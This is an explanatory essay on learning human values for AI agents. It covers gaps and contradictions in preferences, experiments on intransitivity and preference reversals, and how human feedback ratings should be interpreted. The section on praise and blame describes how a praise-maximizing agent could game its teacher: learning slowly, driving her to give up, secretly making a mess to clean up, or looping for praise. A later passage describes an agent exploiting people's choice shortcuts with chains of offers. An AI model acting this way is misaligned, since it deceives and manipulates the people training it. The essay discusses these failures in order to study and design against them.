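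Money gambles are a mild test, since all the outcomes are amounts of the same thing. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin.

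| Answer | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular patient | 751 | 581 |
| The less popular patient | 149 | 74 |
| Flip a coin | not offered | 275 |

McElfresh and colleagues let one group flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, and required another group to choose. The less popular patients got 17% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could flip, they would have about 23% if each flip counts as a tie, with half a vote for each patient, and 11% if the flips are dropped as uninformative. A statistical test rejected both ways of counting. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have chosen the less popular patient about 29% of the time if forced, so they leaned towards the more popular patient, but less strongly than people who were willing to choose.

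People who flip a coin between two options may still prefer one of them. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people flipped a coin when they could. They could evidently rank the two patients, and may have thought it unfair to decide between them based on one drink a week. An agent that took their coin flips to mean they had no preference would have been wrong.

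In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict when each of 106 people flipped a coin. For 29 of them, the best rule was that they flip when the patients are close in value. For 22, it was that they flip when both patients seem highly deserving. The rule closest to Chang's description, that people flip unless one patient is better in every respect, was best for nobody. That rule does not directly test parity, because it does not require the patients to be similar in value overall. Every rule of this kind in the study also assumed that the person has an underlying value for each patient, so although the study could explain indecision, it could not show that values were missing.

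*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports a newer test that identifies choices which broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain. The paper attributes deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Together, the experiments make it likely that some people have real gaps in their preferences, even about money. It is much less clear how common these gaps are, because estimates depend on what a researcher counts as being unable to choose.

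### Keeping several value functions

A designer who accepts that a person's valuations have a gap can represent it with more than one value function. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. Cettolin and Riedl name Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) among the theorists who developed models of this kind.

For the two careers, two functions are enough. One gives more weight to security and the other to freedom.

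| Option | Security | Freedom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Accountant with $100 more | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Lumberjack | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Both functions rank the better-paid accountancy job above the original one, but they disagree about whether either job is better than forestry. Assigning each job a single number could not reproduce this pattern. But if a much larger pay rise added 3 points to accountancy on both functions, it would score 9 and 7 against forestry's 4 and 6, and she would prefer accountancy.

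The designers need a way to obtain these functions. *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice* (Feldman and Zhou, 2022) describes an experiment that lets people defer some choices in a list of lotteries. The deferred choices mark out a range, so the researchers obtain an upper and a lower value instead of a single one. For the kitchen with 20 features, obtaining two values for every pair would double the five years of questions.

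The agent still has to act. It can discard any option that every function ranks below another, but several options may remain, with no rule for choosing among them. Averaging the functions gives 5, 5.1 and 5, the same as the forced scores. A cautious rule that judges each option by its lowest score gives 4, 4.1 and 4. Both rules pick the better-paid accountancy job because of the $100.

If the agent instead picks freely among the remaining options, a series of acceptable choices can leave the person worse off. It could swap the better-paid accountancy job for forestry, since neither is better, and later swap forestry for the original accountancy job for the same reason. She would then earn $100 a year less, which is worse under both of her value functions. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any option that every function ranks below something on that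 list. But its state must then include its past choices, which makes the table of states still larger.

A set of value functions also cannot represent every person's preferences. If all the functions rank A above B and B above C, they all rank A above C, so the set can represent someone who leaves some options unranked, but not someone whose preferences are circular. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which completeness and transitivity fail together, and notes that nobody has yet tested a standard model of choice under uncertainty that allows both failures.

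### Returning the choice to the person

Chang proposes that an AI system should be able to report that a choice is hard. Existing systems, as she describes them, can recommend one option, recommend the other, or treat the two as equal and flip a coin. Her design adds "hard choice" as a fourth result and hands those decisions to people.

Her main example is a hiring system that rates candidates on qualities such as productivity, creativity in a team and loyalty, using people's judgments of those qualities instead of stand-ins such as where a candidate went to school. It rates Arun as more productive, Bing as a more creative colleague, and the two as on a par overall. The hiring committee then reviews both candidates and can respond in two ways.

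The committee may commit to productivity as something the firm stands for. The system then increases the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, while keeping its earlier rankings. Later candidates who would have been a hard choice may now have a clear order. Or the committee may "drift", Chang's term for choosing Arun for good reasons without taking a stand on productivity in general. The system then records that Arun got the job but still treats the pair as a hard choice.

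Chang argues that the system must not replace the committee's decision with a prediction, however accurate. In her view, a commitment can give an option value that it did not have before, so without the commitment there is no such value to predict. The designers never extract a complete value function to copy, because part of it doesn't exist until the person decides. A reader who rejects this account of commitment could still use the design, and Chang notes that the design's mathematics may suit other explanations of hard choices.

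A drawback of Chang's system is that it needs people to be available. She accepts that it could never be fully autonomous, that it may be too slow for some uses, and that its results depend on the order in which hard cases arrive. She considers the need for people appropriate in areas such as sentencing and foster care. The system was unfinished at the time of the draft, which describes many difficulties in building it.

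An artificial agent must also recognise hard cases, and language models have done this poorly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave kidney choices like those of McElfresh and colleagues to models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when that was an explicit option. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most of them.

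Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human answers. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 45% of new answers to predicting 66%, about as well as a small neural network trained only on this data. The trained models often flipped a coin, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, since the training data combined answers from 132 people who were undecided about different things. A system that learned from one person might do better, but it would have far fewer answers to learn from.

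### Acting on an uncertain ranking

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar design from a different starting point. He begins with population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, and with theorems showing that no complete ranking satisfies several attractive principles at once. One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles:

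1. Take a population in which everybody has an excellent life. Making these people happier and adding others whose lives are just worth living does not make the outcome worse.
2. If enough people have joined, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even if everyone's welfare is only slightly above that of the people added.
3. A population of the same size in which everyone is equal and slightly happier again is better, although these lives are still only just worth living.
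4. Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives that are only just worth living.

If the population in step 4 is also the starting point, steps 1 to 3 imply that the last population is better than the first, which contradicts step 4. Eckersley argues that training an agent on human judgments does not remove the conflict, because people who find all four principles convincing will express them in their answers. If the trained system must produce a single ranking, it has to violate at least one of the principles.

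Eckersley's alternative is to leave some of the comparisons open, and he proves that at least two in any such circle must be uncertain. If the agent is undecided only about step 4, the three steps it accepts already imply that the last population is better, which settles step 4.

The agent could also give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has a 25% chance or more of being wrong. In a circle of *k* comparisons, at least one has a chance of 1/*k* or more of being wrong.

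A teacher who rejects one of the principles does not have this gap in their valuations. Some philosophers do reject one, accepting for example that a large enough population of lives barely worth living can be better than a small one of excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a high-stakes system while there is so little agreement about it. That is a reason for caution in systems that act for the public, but it matters less for an agent meant to copy one person.

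Eckersley suggests that an agent use probabilities to decide when to act. It would take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose the agent gives the accountancy job a 50% chance of being better than forestry, and the extra $100 raises this to 51%. If the required lead is ten percentage points, the agent would still ask. The rule avoids the false precision of scoring the options 5.1 and 5, although the designers have to choose the margin. It suits ignorance about which career is better more than it suits parity. If neither career is better, there is no fact for the 51% estimate to be right about, and an agent that leaves the comparison open describes the person more accurately.

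Eckersley lists other things an undecided agent could do when nobody is available to ask, including choosing at random, treating the options as equal, looking for a clearly better action, or doing nothing. He considers none of them ideal. Looking for a better action takes time, and treating the options as equal brings back the tie that the small-improvement argument rejects. An agent that chooses at random could end up replacing most of the grandmother's china. Doing nothing keeps both possibilities open for the cracked cup, but if the cup is slipping off the table, it will break while the agent waits for an answer.

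## Valuations that contradict one another

A teacher who leaves no gaps can still give valuations that do not fit together. Designers may find this harder to notice than a gap, because a complete table of Q values never breaks the Bellman equation. Whatever five numbers the cup's owner writes down, exactly one reward function makes them correct, provided the designers know what each action leads to and how much she discounts delay. Rearranging the equation gives that function:

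r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − discount × expected best Q in the next state

She originally rated carrying the cup to the sink at 9, which implies a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the carrying itself. A rating of 12 would imply a reward of 3, as though she enjoyed moving cups, and a rating of 6 would imply −3, as though she disliked it. She would endorse neither reward, because she only wants a clean cup. Either new rating also changes the implied reward for waiting at the table, because waiting leaves the cup where the agent can carry it at the next step.

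| Rating for carrying | Implied reward for carrying | Implied reward for waiting at the table | What the agent does at the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | Carries the cup |
| 12 | 3 | −2.7 | Carries the cup |
| 6 | −3 | 0.81 | Waits forever |

With a rating of 6 for carrying, the 8.1 for waiting is the highest rating at the table, so the agent never picks up the cup. The equation still balances, because a reward of 0.81 at every step, discounted by 0.9, adds up to 8.1, but a reward for waiting implies that the person likes having dirty cups on the table.

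To catch the mistake, the designers have to ask her something else, such as what she likes about each step or which action she would choose. They also need the right discount factor. If she did not discount delay, her original five ratings would imply that every delay lowers her total reward by about 1.

A person's answers contradict one another when no single value function could produce all of them. She may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. She may also rate one option higher but choose another, or answer the same question differently on different occasions.

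### Preferences that run in a circle

No table of numbers can represent preferences that run in a circle, but a sensible rule can produce them. Suppose an employer comparing two candidates picks the one with the higher intelligence score, unless the gap is three points or less. The employer considers gaps that small unreliable and picks the more experienced candidate instead. Ann scores 120 and has six years of experience, Ben scores 122 and has four, and Cal scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal on experience, but prefers Cal to Ann on intelligence.

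Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to detect people using a rule of this kind. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the fifth offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some participants to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

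Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. Six of the eight made majority choices that ran in a circle somewhere, and the result was significant for five by his statistical test. One participant chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but he chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time.

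Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices between pairs of options can form a cycle even if the person has a consistent ranking at every moment. They imagine an academic adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. On Monday she ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesday her order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Friday it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

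If a person switches between rankings, and each ranking is transitive, there are limits on how often she can make each choice. For example, if she prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, she must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, Tversky's participant should have chosen the first gamble over the fifth in at least five of his 20 choices. He did so in three, but a gap this small could be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together, only one of Tversky's eight participants violated them by a statistically significant amount.

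They also ran a new experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for inconsistency. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles, including an updated version of Tversky's. One student broke the limits significantly in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce, so it may have missed some circles but probably not many strong ones.

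This reanalysis preserves transitivity but makes direct transfer harder. The adviser is consistent on any given day, but she has three rankings, and one table can represent them only if the state includes the day of the week. If the designers leave out the day and average her rankings, the three places tie, although she is never indifferent between them. They can add the day once they know it matters, but the cause of a change in preference is often harder to see than a teaching timetable. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats that normally disliked very salty tastes began to want and like them when their bodies lacked salt. Each such internal condition the designers must include makes the table larger.

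Researchers still disagree about whether people have genuinely circular preferences. *Risky Decision Making* lists several studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of his lottery task and found many individuals whose majority choices were predictably circular. The objection about changing rankings applies to these majority choices too, so finding more of them cannot settle the dispute.

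Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to test whether such circles were genuine or the result of random errors. People are slower and make more errors when choices are close, so a circle produced by random errors should contain at least one slow choice. In a simple check, they counted a choice as slow if the participant's average time for it was above that participant's median. In one earlier experiment, participants' majority choices formed an average of 19.5 circles out of a possible 95, and 54% of these contained only fast choices. In another, they formed an average of 47.2 circles out of a possible 306, and 90% contained only fast choices. Using a more formal method that does not assume any particular pattern of errors, the researchers also concluded that a substantial share of the circles was genuine.

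That conclusion assumes that a quick choice reflects a clear preference. A person might instead choose quickly because she is following a simple rule, such as comparing only the prizes when the chances seem alike. But Tversky explained circles as the result of such rules, so this possibility supports the claim that circles are not random errors.

The most common circular preferences that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found were chains of small trade-offs that people accepted one at a time but reversed when they saw the total. In Tversky's example, a buyer wants the simplest version of a car, for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, a good radio and other extras, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car. The buyer accepts them all and the price rises to $2,593, but the buyer may then prefer the simple car because the extras together are not worth $504. An agent that learned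 from the buyer's separate decisions would buy every extra.

### Ratings that disagree with choices

There is stronger evidence for a conflict between the numbers people give to options and the choices they make between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets like these:

- Safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
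- Riskier bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants later saw each bet alone and stated the lowest price they would accept for the right to play it. Someone with a single value for each bet should put the higher price on the bet she chose. But of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

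In the second experiment, 66 students judged 49 pairs of bets and stated the most they would pay to play each bet. No money changed hands in the first two experiments. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice three times, and before the third time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. They set each selling price three times in the same way, under rules that made it best to name exactly what the bet was worth to them.

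| Experiment | Choices of the safer bet followed by a higher price for the riskier one | Choices of the riskier bet followed by a higher price for the safer one |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Equal amounts of random error in choosing and in pricing would have produced both kinds of reversal equally often. If people really preferred the riskier bets and priced them accurately, choosing almost at random would have produced a lopsided pattern close to the one in the first row, but two findings suggest that they didn't choose that way. People in the first experiment described their preferences as fairly strong, averaging about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as strong when their prices later contradicted them. In the second experiment, people's choices closely followed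 the possible losses: they picked the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier one had the larger loss, and 34% of the time when it had the smaller loss.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people arrive at each answer. Someone naming a price starts with the amount to win and adjusts down too little for the chance of losing. This has little effect on the price of a bet that wins $4 almost every time, but it greatly inflates the price of a riskier bet with a $16 prize. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below the true average winnings for the safer bets and $3.56 above them for the riskier ones. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Accordingly, in the second experiment, the size of the prizes predicted people's prices but not their choices, while the size of the losses predicted their choices but not their prices.

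In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work with casino patrons in Las Vegas instead of students in a laboratory. The patrons also reversed their preferences, including on bets that would lose them money on average.

Designers of a direct transfer have to decide whether to collect numbers or choices, and these experiments suggest that the decision can change what the agent prefers. A Q value is a number for one option considered alone, much like a price. An agent built from the participants' prices would often take the riskier bet, while one built from their choices between the same bets would more often take the safer one. Tesauro had good practical reasons for replacing scores with an expert's recorded moves in backgammon, but a change of this kind may also replace one set of preferences with another.

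### Different answers to the same question

People also give different answers to the same question when it is repeated. In Tversky's main experiment, eight participants chose repeatedly between the gambles in each of ten pairs, and on average they gave their more frequent answer about 70% of the time. Ordinary preferences are probably more stable than this, because Tversky selected the participants and designed the gambles to be close in value. Even so, Regenwetter and colleagues remark that it is not uncommon in such experiments for someone to choose each of two options about half the time.

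A person can change her answer without changing her values. Under the logit rule, the cup's owner picks washing over asking 88% of the time. If the designers ask her twice, she gives the same answer both times in about 79% of cases (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). She contradicts herself in the other 21%, although her values stay at 10 and 8.

When people label the outputs of AI systems, designers need to distinguish this kind of self-disagreement from disagreement between people. Suppose that two labellers, picked at random from a large group, agree on which of two answers is better 62.5% of the time. This could happen if every labeller picks the first answer on 75% of occasions, or if three-quarters of them always pick the first answer and the rest always pick the second. In the first case, a labeller agrees with her own earlier judgment 62.5% of the time, while in the second she always does.

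In the first group, designers could find the preference that everybody shares by collecting more judgments of the same pair. In the second, pooling the judgments would erase the view of a quarter of the labellers, each of whom was perfectly consistent. Even with several people's judgments of each pair, designers cannot tell the two groups apart unless some labellers judge the same pair again. The repeat must come after enough time, or enough other pairs, that the labeller does not just remember her first answer.

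A labeller who gives consistent answers may still not have one stable valuation, because she may react to the wording of the question in the same way every time. Sotala cites 1981 work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as evidence that people break the axioms of utility theory and so have no consistent utility function. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the AI safety writer Luke Muehlhauser also drew on the two psychologists to argue that behaviour often depends on how options are framed rather than on a desire for a particular outcome.

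In the kitchen, the designers might ask the owner about rinsing ten glasses in very hot water. They could describe the same outcome by telling her that nine glasses will survive or that one will crack. If she approves the rinse under the first wording and rejects it under the second, her table needs two values for a single state-action pair. A designer who always used the first wording would get her approval each time and never discover the problem.

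### When averaging removes the contradiction

A defender of direct transfer can reply that the inconsistency is random error around a stable value function, which designers can remove by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. Averaging works if the person's underlying value stays the same, her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and one error does not affect the next.

Suppose the cup's owner values washing at 10 and waiting at 9, but each rating she gives has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If she rates each action once, she has a 36% chance of rating waiting above washing, and an agent that copied ratings in that order would keep waiting and never wash the cup. The chance that her average ratings are in the wrong order falls to 8% if she rates each action 16 times, and to about 0.2% if she rates each 64 times.

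Repetition makes the size problem worse. Going through the 20-feature kitchen table 16 times would take 80 years instead of five. If a rule that adds up single features describes the owner's values well enough, going through its 210 questions 16 times takes less than five hours, so averaging the answers is practical.

Random error in a teacher's choices can be useful, because if she always picked the option she valued more, her choices would show how she ranks the options but not how much more she values one than another.

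Averaging does not remove errors that tend in the same direction. Students overpriced the riskier bets by an average of $3.56, and asking more students would only measure that overpricing more precisely. Care and repetition also did not remove the reversals in the experiment with real money, although that experiment had only 14 participants.

Some choices under risk also conflict with how the Bellman equation averages over outcomes. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice divides both chances by four. If winning nothing is worth zero, the first preference implies that the value of $30 is more than 0.8 times the value of $40, and the second implies that it is less. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*,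 Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested whether random error could explain it in new experimental data and found a systematic preference that error could not account for. A Q table could still contain this person's ratings of all four gambles, but only by attaching a reward to the act of gambling itself.

The designers could still treat a systematic effect as a bias and subtract it. For the bets, they could lower the prices of the riskier ones until they matched the choices, or leave the prices alone and correct the choices. To know which answers contain the bias, they would need to know the person's true value for each bet, which the prices and choices were supposed to reveal.

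People may have no stable value to copy if they construct their preferences while answering. On this view, someone asked to price a gamble bases the answer on the prize, someone asked to choose between gambles bases it on the possible losses, and neither reports a value that existed before the question. The experiments on preference reversals fit this account well but do not prove it, because a person could have a stable value and report it badly in one or both tasks.

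If preferences are constructed, the average of a person's answers to different kinds of question depends on how often the designers use each kind. Suppose numerical ratings put the riskier of two options ahead by 1 and comparisons put the safer one ahead by 1. An equal mixture produces a tie, while 60% ratings favours the riskier option and 60% comparisons favours the safer one. The designers' choice of questionnaire therefore determines what the agent prefers.

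Whether people already have a preference or construct it when asked probably depends on the choice. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for 20 years is unlikely to construct her preference for it during an interview, so averaging her answers would work well for designers. Preferences between unfamiliar gambles, or about what a machine should do in a situation she has never met, could depend more on how the question is asked.

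### What decides which answer gives way

Another reply is that people would remove the contradictions themselves if somebody pointed them out. Most of Tversky's participants thought that people's preferences are transitive and ought to be. He also cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people who saw their own circular choices tended to change them.

In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He selected 15 of 36 students and designed applicants to suit the way each of them chose. About 31% of the sets of three choices ran in a circle, compared with the 20% that random variation around the best-fitting consistent ranking would have produced. None of the 15 had noticed. One of them, on seeing his answers, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere". But when Tversky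 explained the rule that led to the circle, he called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it before.

The student wanted consistent preferences but also approved of a rule that makes them inconsistent. His wish for consistency does not determine which choice he should change. If he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he can remove the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal puts a different option at the top of his ranking. In practice, the outcome might depend on which pair the interviewer brings up last. Tversky similarly points out that if an employer with circular preferences compares job candidates in pairs and eliminates the loser each time, the order of the comparisons determines who gets the job.

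Tversky doubted that circular choices are necessarily irrational. Weighing every feature of every option is hard work, and a shortcut that ignores small differences may come very close to what the person prefers. If so, she has a stable preference behind the shortcut, and more careful questions should bring her answers closer to it. He added that people who use such shortcuts assume that the world is not arranged to exploit them. A salesman with a list of extras can already exploit these shortcuts, and an agent that searched for sequences of offers the person would accept could do so much more effectively.

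A person's valuations can conflict even when she makes no mistake and takes no shortcut. Turchin and Denkenberger describe AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of a person who does not want to live beyond 100 but will want, in every year of her life, to survive until the next. Both preferences are sincere and predictable, but she cannot satisfy both, and asking her more often will only confirm that she holds them.

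Armstrong argues that any model of human values includes an assumption about which part of a person's motivation counts for more, which he calls a normative assumption. When a person's answers conflict, he has suggested rejecting the one the person later regrets. Turchin and Denkenberger object that this would give designers no information about somebody who regretted every choice. Muehlhauser would instead favour the mental system that works out the consequences of actions over those that run on habit and reflex.

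Sotala's examples show why designers might not want an agent to automatically favour a person's behaviour over their other valuations. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one psychological test, children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so an agent that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala gives more weight to what people like than to what they only feel driven to do, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Such a rule may be good, but designers who use it are adding something to the person's own valuations.

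They could leave the decision to the person instead. Suppose they tell the cup's owner that her 12 for carrying implies a reward of 3 for moving a cup. She could call the 12 a mistake and lower it to 9. She could keep it and raise washing to 13.3, because she realises a clean cup matters more to her than she had thought, and adjust the ratings for waiting to match. Or she could accept that she enjoys carrying cups. All three answers resolve the contradiction, and in the one-cup kitchen they all lead the agent to carry the cup to the sink and wash it. The choice matters if the agent can also carry the cup back to the table. The agent still washes the cup if she lowers the 12 or raises the value of washing. But if she accepts the reward of 3, an agent that works from the implied rewards will carry the cup back and forth forever, because when the cup starts on the table, doing that is worth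 15.8, while carrying it once and washing it is worth 12.

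## What people express when they rate an agent's actions

Suppose the cup's owner has removed every contradiction, left no gaps and settled on her original five ratings. The designers then have a complete and consistent table, but they still need to know what its numbers measure. If they ask her to rate waiting at the sink, she could answer in several ways:

| What she rates | Her rating for waiting at the sink |
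|---|---|
| The step itself (reward) | 0 |
| The step and everything that follows (value) | 9 |
| The step compared with the best one available | −1 |
| The step compared with what the agent usually does | depends on the agent |

The last rating depends on how the agent already behaves. Suppose an agent picks washing, waiting or asking at random whenever it is at the sink. Its prospects there are worth 8.57, which is its usual standard. Waiting once is worth 0.9 × 8.57, or 7.71, which is 0.86 below that standard, while washing is 1.43 above it. Once the agent has learned to wash every time, its usual standard is 10 and washing is no longer an improvement. A teacher who rates progress therefore praises washing at first and later stops, although she wants clean cups as much as ever. Designers who took her ratings as rewards would conclude that she had lost interest in clean cups. *Interactive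 Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) examines feedback that changes with the agent's behaviour. A teacher might also use a rating as a message, such as "keep going", in which case its size may mean very little.

The agent's design has to match what the ratings mean. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe "myopic" agents, which follow the person's advice about the current step and ignore its long-term effects. This works if the ratings are values, but if they are rewards, the agent has to add them up over time. An agent that adds up the owner's values waits at the sink forever, because waiting gives a total of 90 and washing the cup gives only 10. A myopic agent that receives her rewards has no basis for choosing between carrying the cup and leaving it on the table, since both steps earn 0.

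### How human trainers use praise and blame

Researchers have studied what people's ratings mean by having people train simple agents. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, an early framework for this kind of training, in 2009. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) surveys such systems and argues that every learning algorithm relies on some interpretation of its teacher. For example, an agent that tries to maximize praise and minimize blame relies on the assumption that praise and blame are rewards and penalties.

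Cederborg tests this assumption by asking which ways of collecting praise a designer would count as a success. If a teacher gives more praise than blame and stops once the agent has learned its task, the agent gains by learning slowly, and if she gives mostly blame, it gains by making her give up. It can also earn praise by secretly making a mess and then cleaning it up. A designer who would call these strategies failures wants the agent to do what the teacher wants rather than collect praise.

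Experiments with people support this distinction. In one set that Cederborg describes, an agent moved to a bad location and then returned to its starting point through a series of good actions. People tended to give more praise than blame over the whole loop. Similarly, a teacher in the kitchen might give −1 when the agent carries the cup from the sink back to the table and +2 when it brings the cup to the sink again. An agent that collects praise then gains 1 on every round trip, so it has a reason to keep making them.

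Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how designers can add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The designers give each state a score and base the added reward only on changes in that score. If the table scores 0 and the sink scores 2, bringing the cup from the table to the sink adds 2 and taking it back subtracts 2, so without discounting a round trip adds nothing. The trainers in the loop experiment did not balance their praise and blame this way.

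Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues with a similar result. People often rated how good an action was compared with the best one available, and an agent that took those ratings as rewards could learn to stay in states that earned nothing. Ho and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2019 paper, *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. If they are right, a person who praises the agent for bringing the cup to the sink is telling it that this was the right thing to do, and the agent has no reason to take the cup away and bring it back for more praise.

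Policy Shaping is one algorithm that uses this interpretation. The agent becomes more likely to take an action in a given state when the teacher approves of it there, and less likely when she disapproves. The agent has no reason to avoid a teacher who gives only blame, because she still gives it plenty of information about what not to do. Cederborg reports that the algorithm has worked well with human teachers. But an agent that learns only which actions a teacher approves of depends on her knowing the right actions, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say she should know a nearly optimal policy.

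The communication view is also incomplete. In the loop experiment, neither model the researchers compared captured everything the trainers did. Trainers also react after a delay, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, so their feedback could refer to the last action, an earlier one or the whole sequence. Some systems give people a separate way to say what should happen next. In the simulation Sophie's Kitchen, for example, the teacher can point to an object on the screen, and the agent takes actions that lead to it.

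Designers could try to remove the ambiguity by telling the teacher to rate each step together with everything that follows. People find this kind of rating hard to assign, which is why Tesauro and Sejnowski avoided it in backgammon. Even if the teacher tries, her button presses may still follow her habits from teaching people or animals.

### Three models of what a comparison expresses

A teacher who compares clips of behaviour doesn't have to give numbers, but designers still need to know why she prefers one clip to another. In *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) discuss three models, each of which gives every clip a score to use in the logit rule.

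- Sum of rewards: the score is the total reward earned during the clip. Christiano and colleagues used this model.
- Regret: the score falls by the amount that each action in the clip is worse than the best one available. Knox and colleagues proposed this model.
- Rewards plus final value: the score is the total reward earned during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends.

The one-cup kitchen shows where the models differ. Each percentage is the chance that the teacher picks the first of two one-step clips, with any final value discounted by one step.

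| First clip and second clip | Sum of rewards | Regret | Rewards plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing; asking | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Carrying from the table; waiting at the table | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Carrying from the table; waiting at the sink | 50% | 73% | 50% |

Someone who wants a clean cup would rather see the agent carry it to the sink than leave it on the table. The sum of rewards cannot explain this preference, because neither step earns a reward. The other two models can, but they predict different preferences for the last pair of clips, both of which end with a dirty cup in the sink. A teacher who judges the agent's decisions prefers the clip in which the agent carries the cup, because the agent wastes a step in the other, while a teacher who judges where the agent ends up has no preference.

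The difference matters most when the teacher is wrong about the world. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a grid with a treasure near its right edge. The teacher believes that an agent leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. But the left edge is a dead end. If the agent knows this, assumes that she knows it too, and interprets her choice as based on regret, it will infer that she places a large reward on the left.

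Under the third model, the designers fit two functions to her choices, one for rewards and one for values. Her mistaken belief that the left edge is close to the treasure then ends up in the values. The agent can keep her rewards, discard her values and plan with its own map. This is a reason not to copy a teacher's value function, which contains her errors about the world as well as her goals.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the teacher's preferences between long-run futures. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one fixed idea of how the agent behaves and how the world works. Her idea may be wrong, but she must expect the effects of any clip to fade in the long run. So the theorem does not cover a teacher who thinks that a broken cup stays broken forever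 and a clean one stays clean.

The third model also recovers the right rewards from a teacher who adds up the rewards in each clip, while the simpler model generally fails with a teacher who looks ahead. The third model is therefore the safer choice for designers who don't know how their teacher decides. But the proof assumes that people choose in a particular way, and it cannot show that they do.

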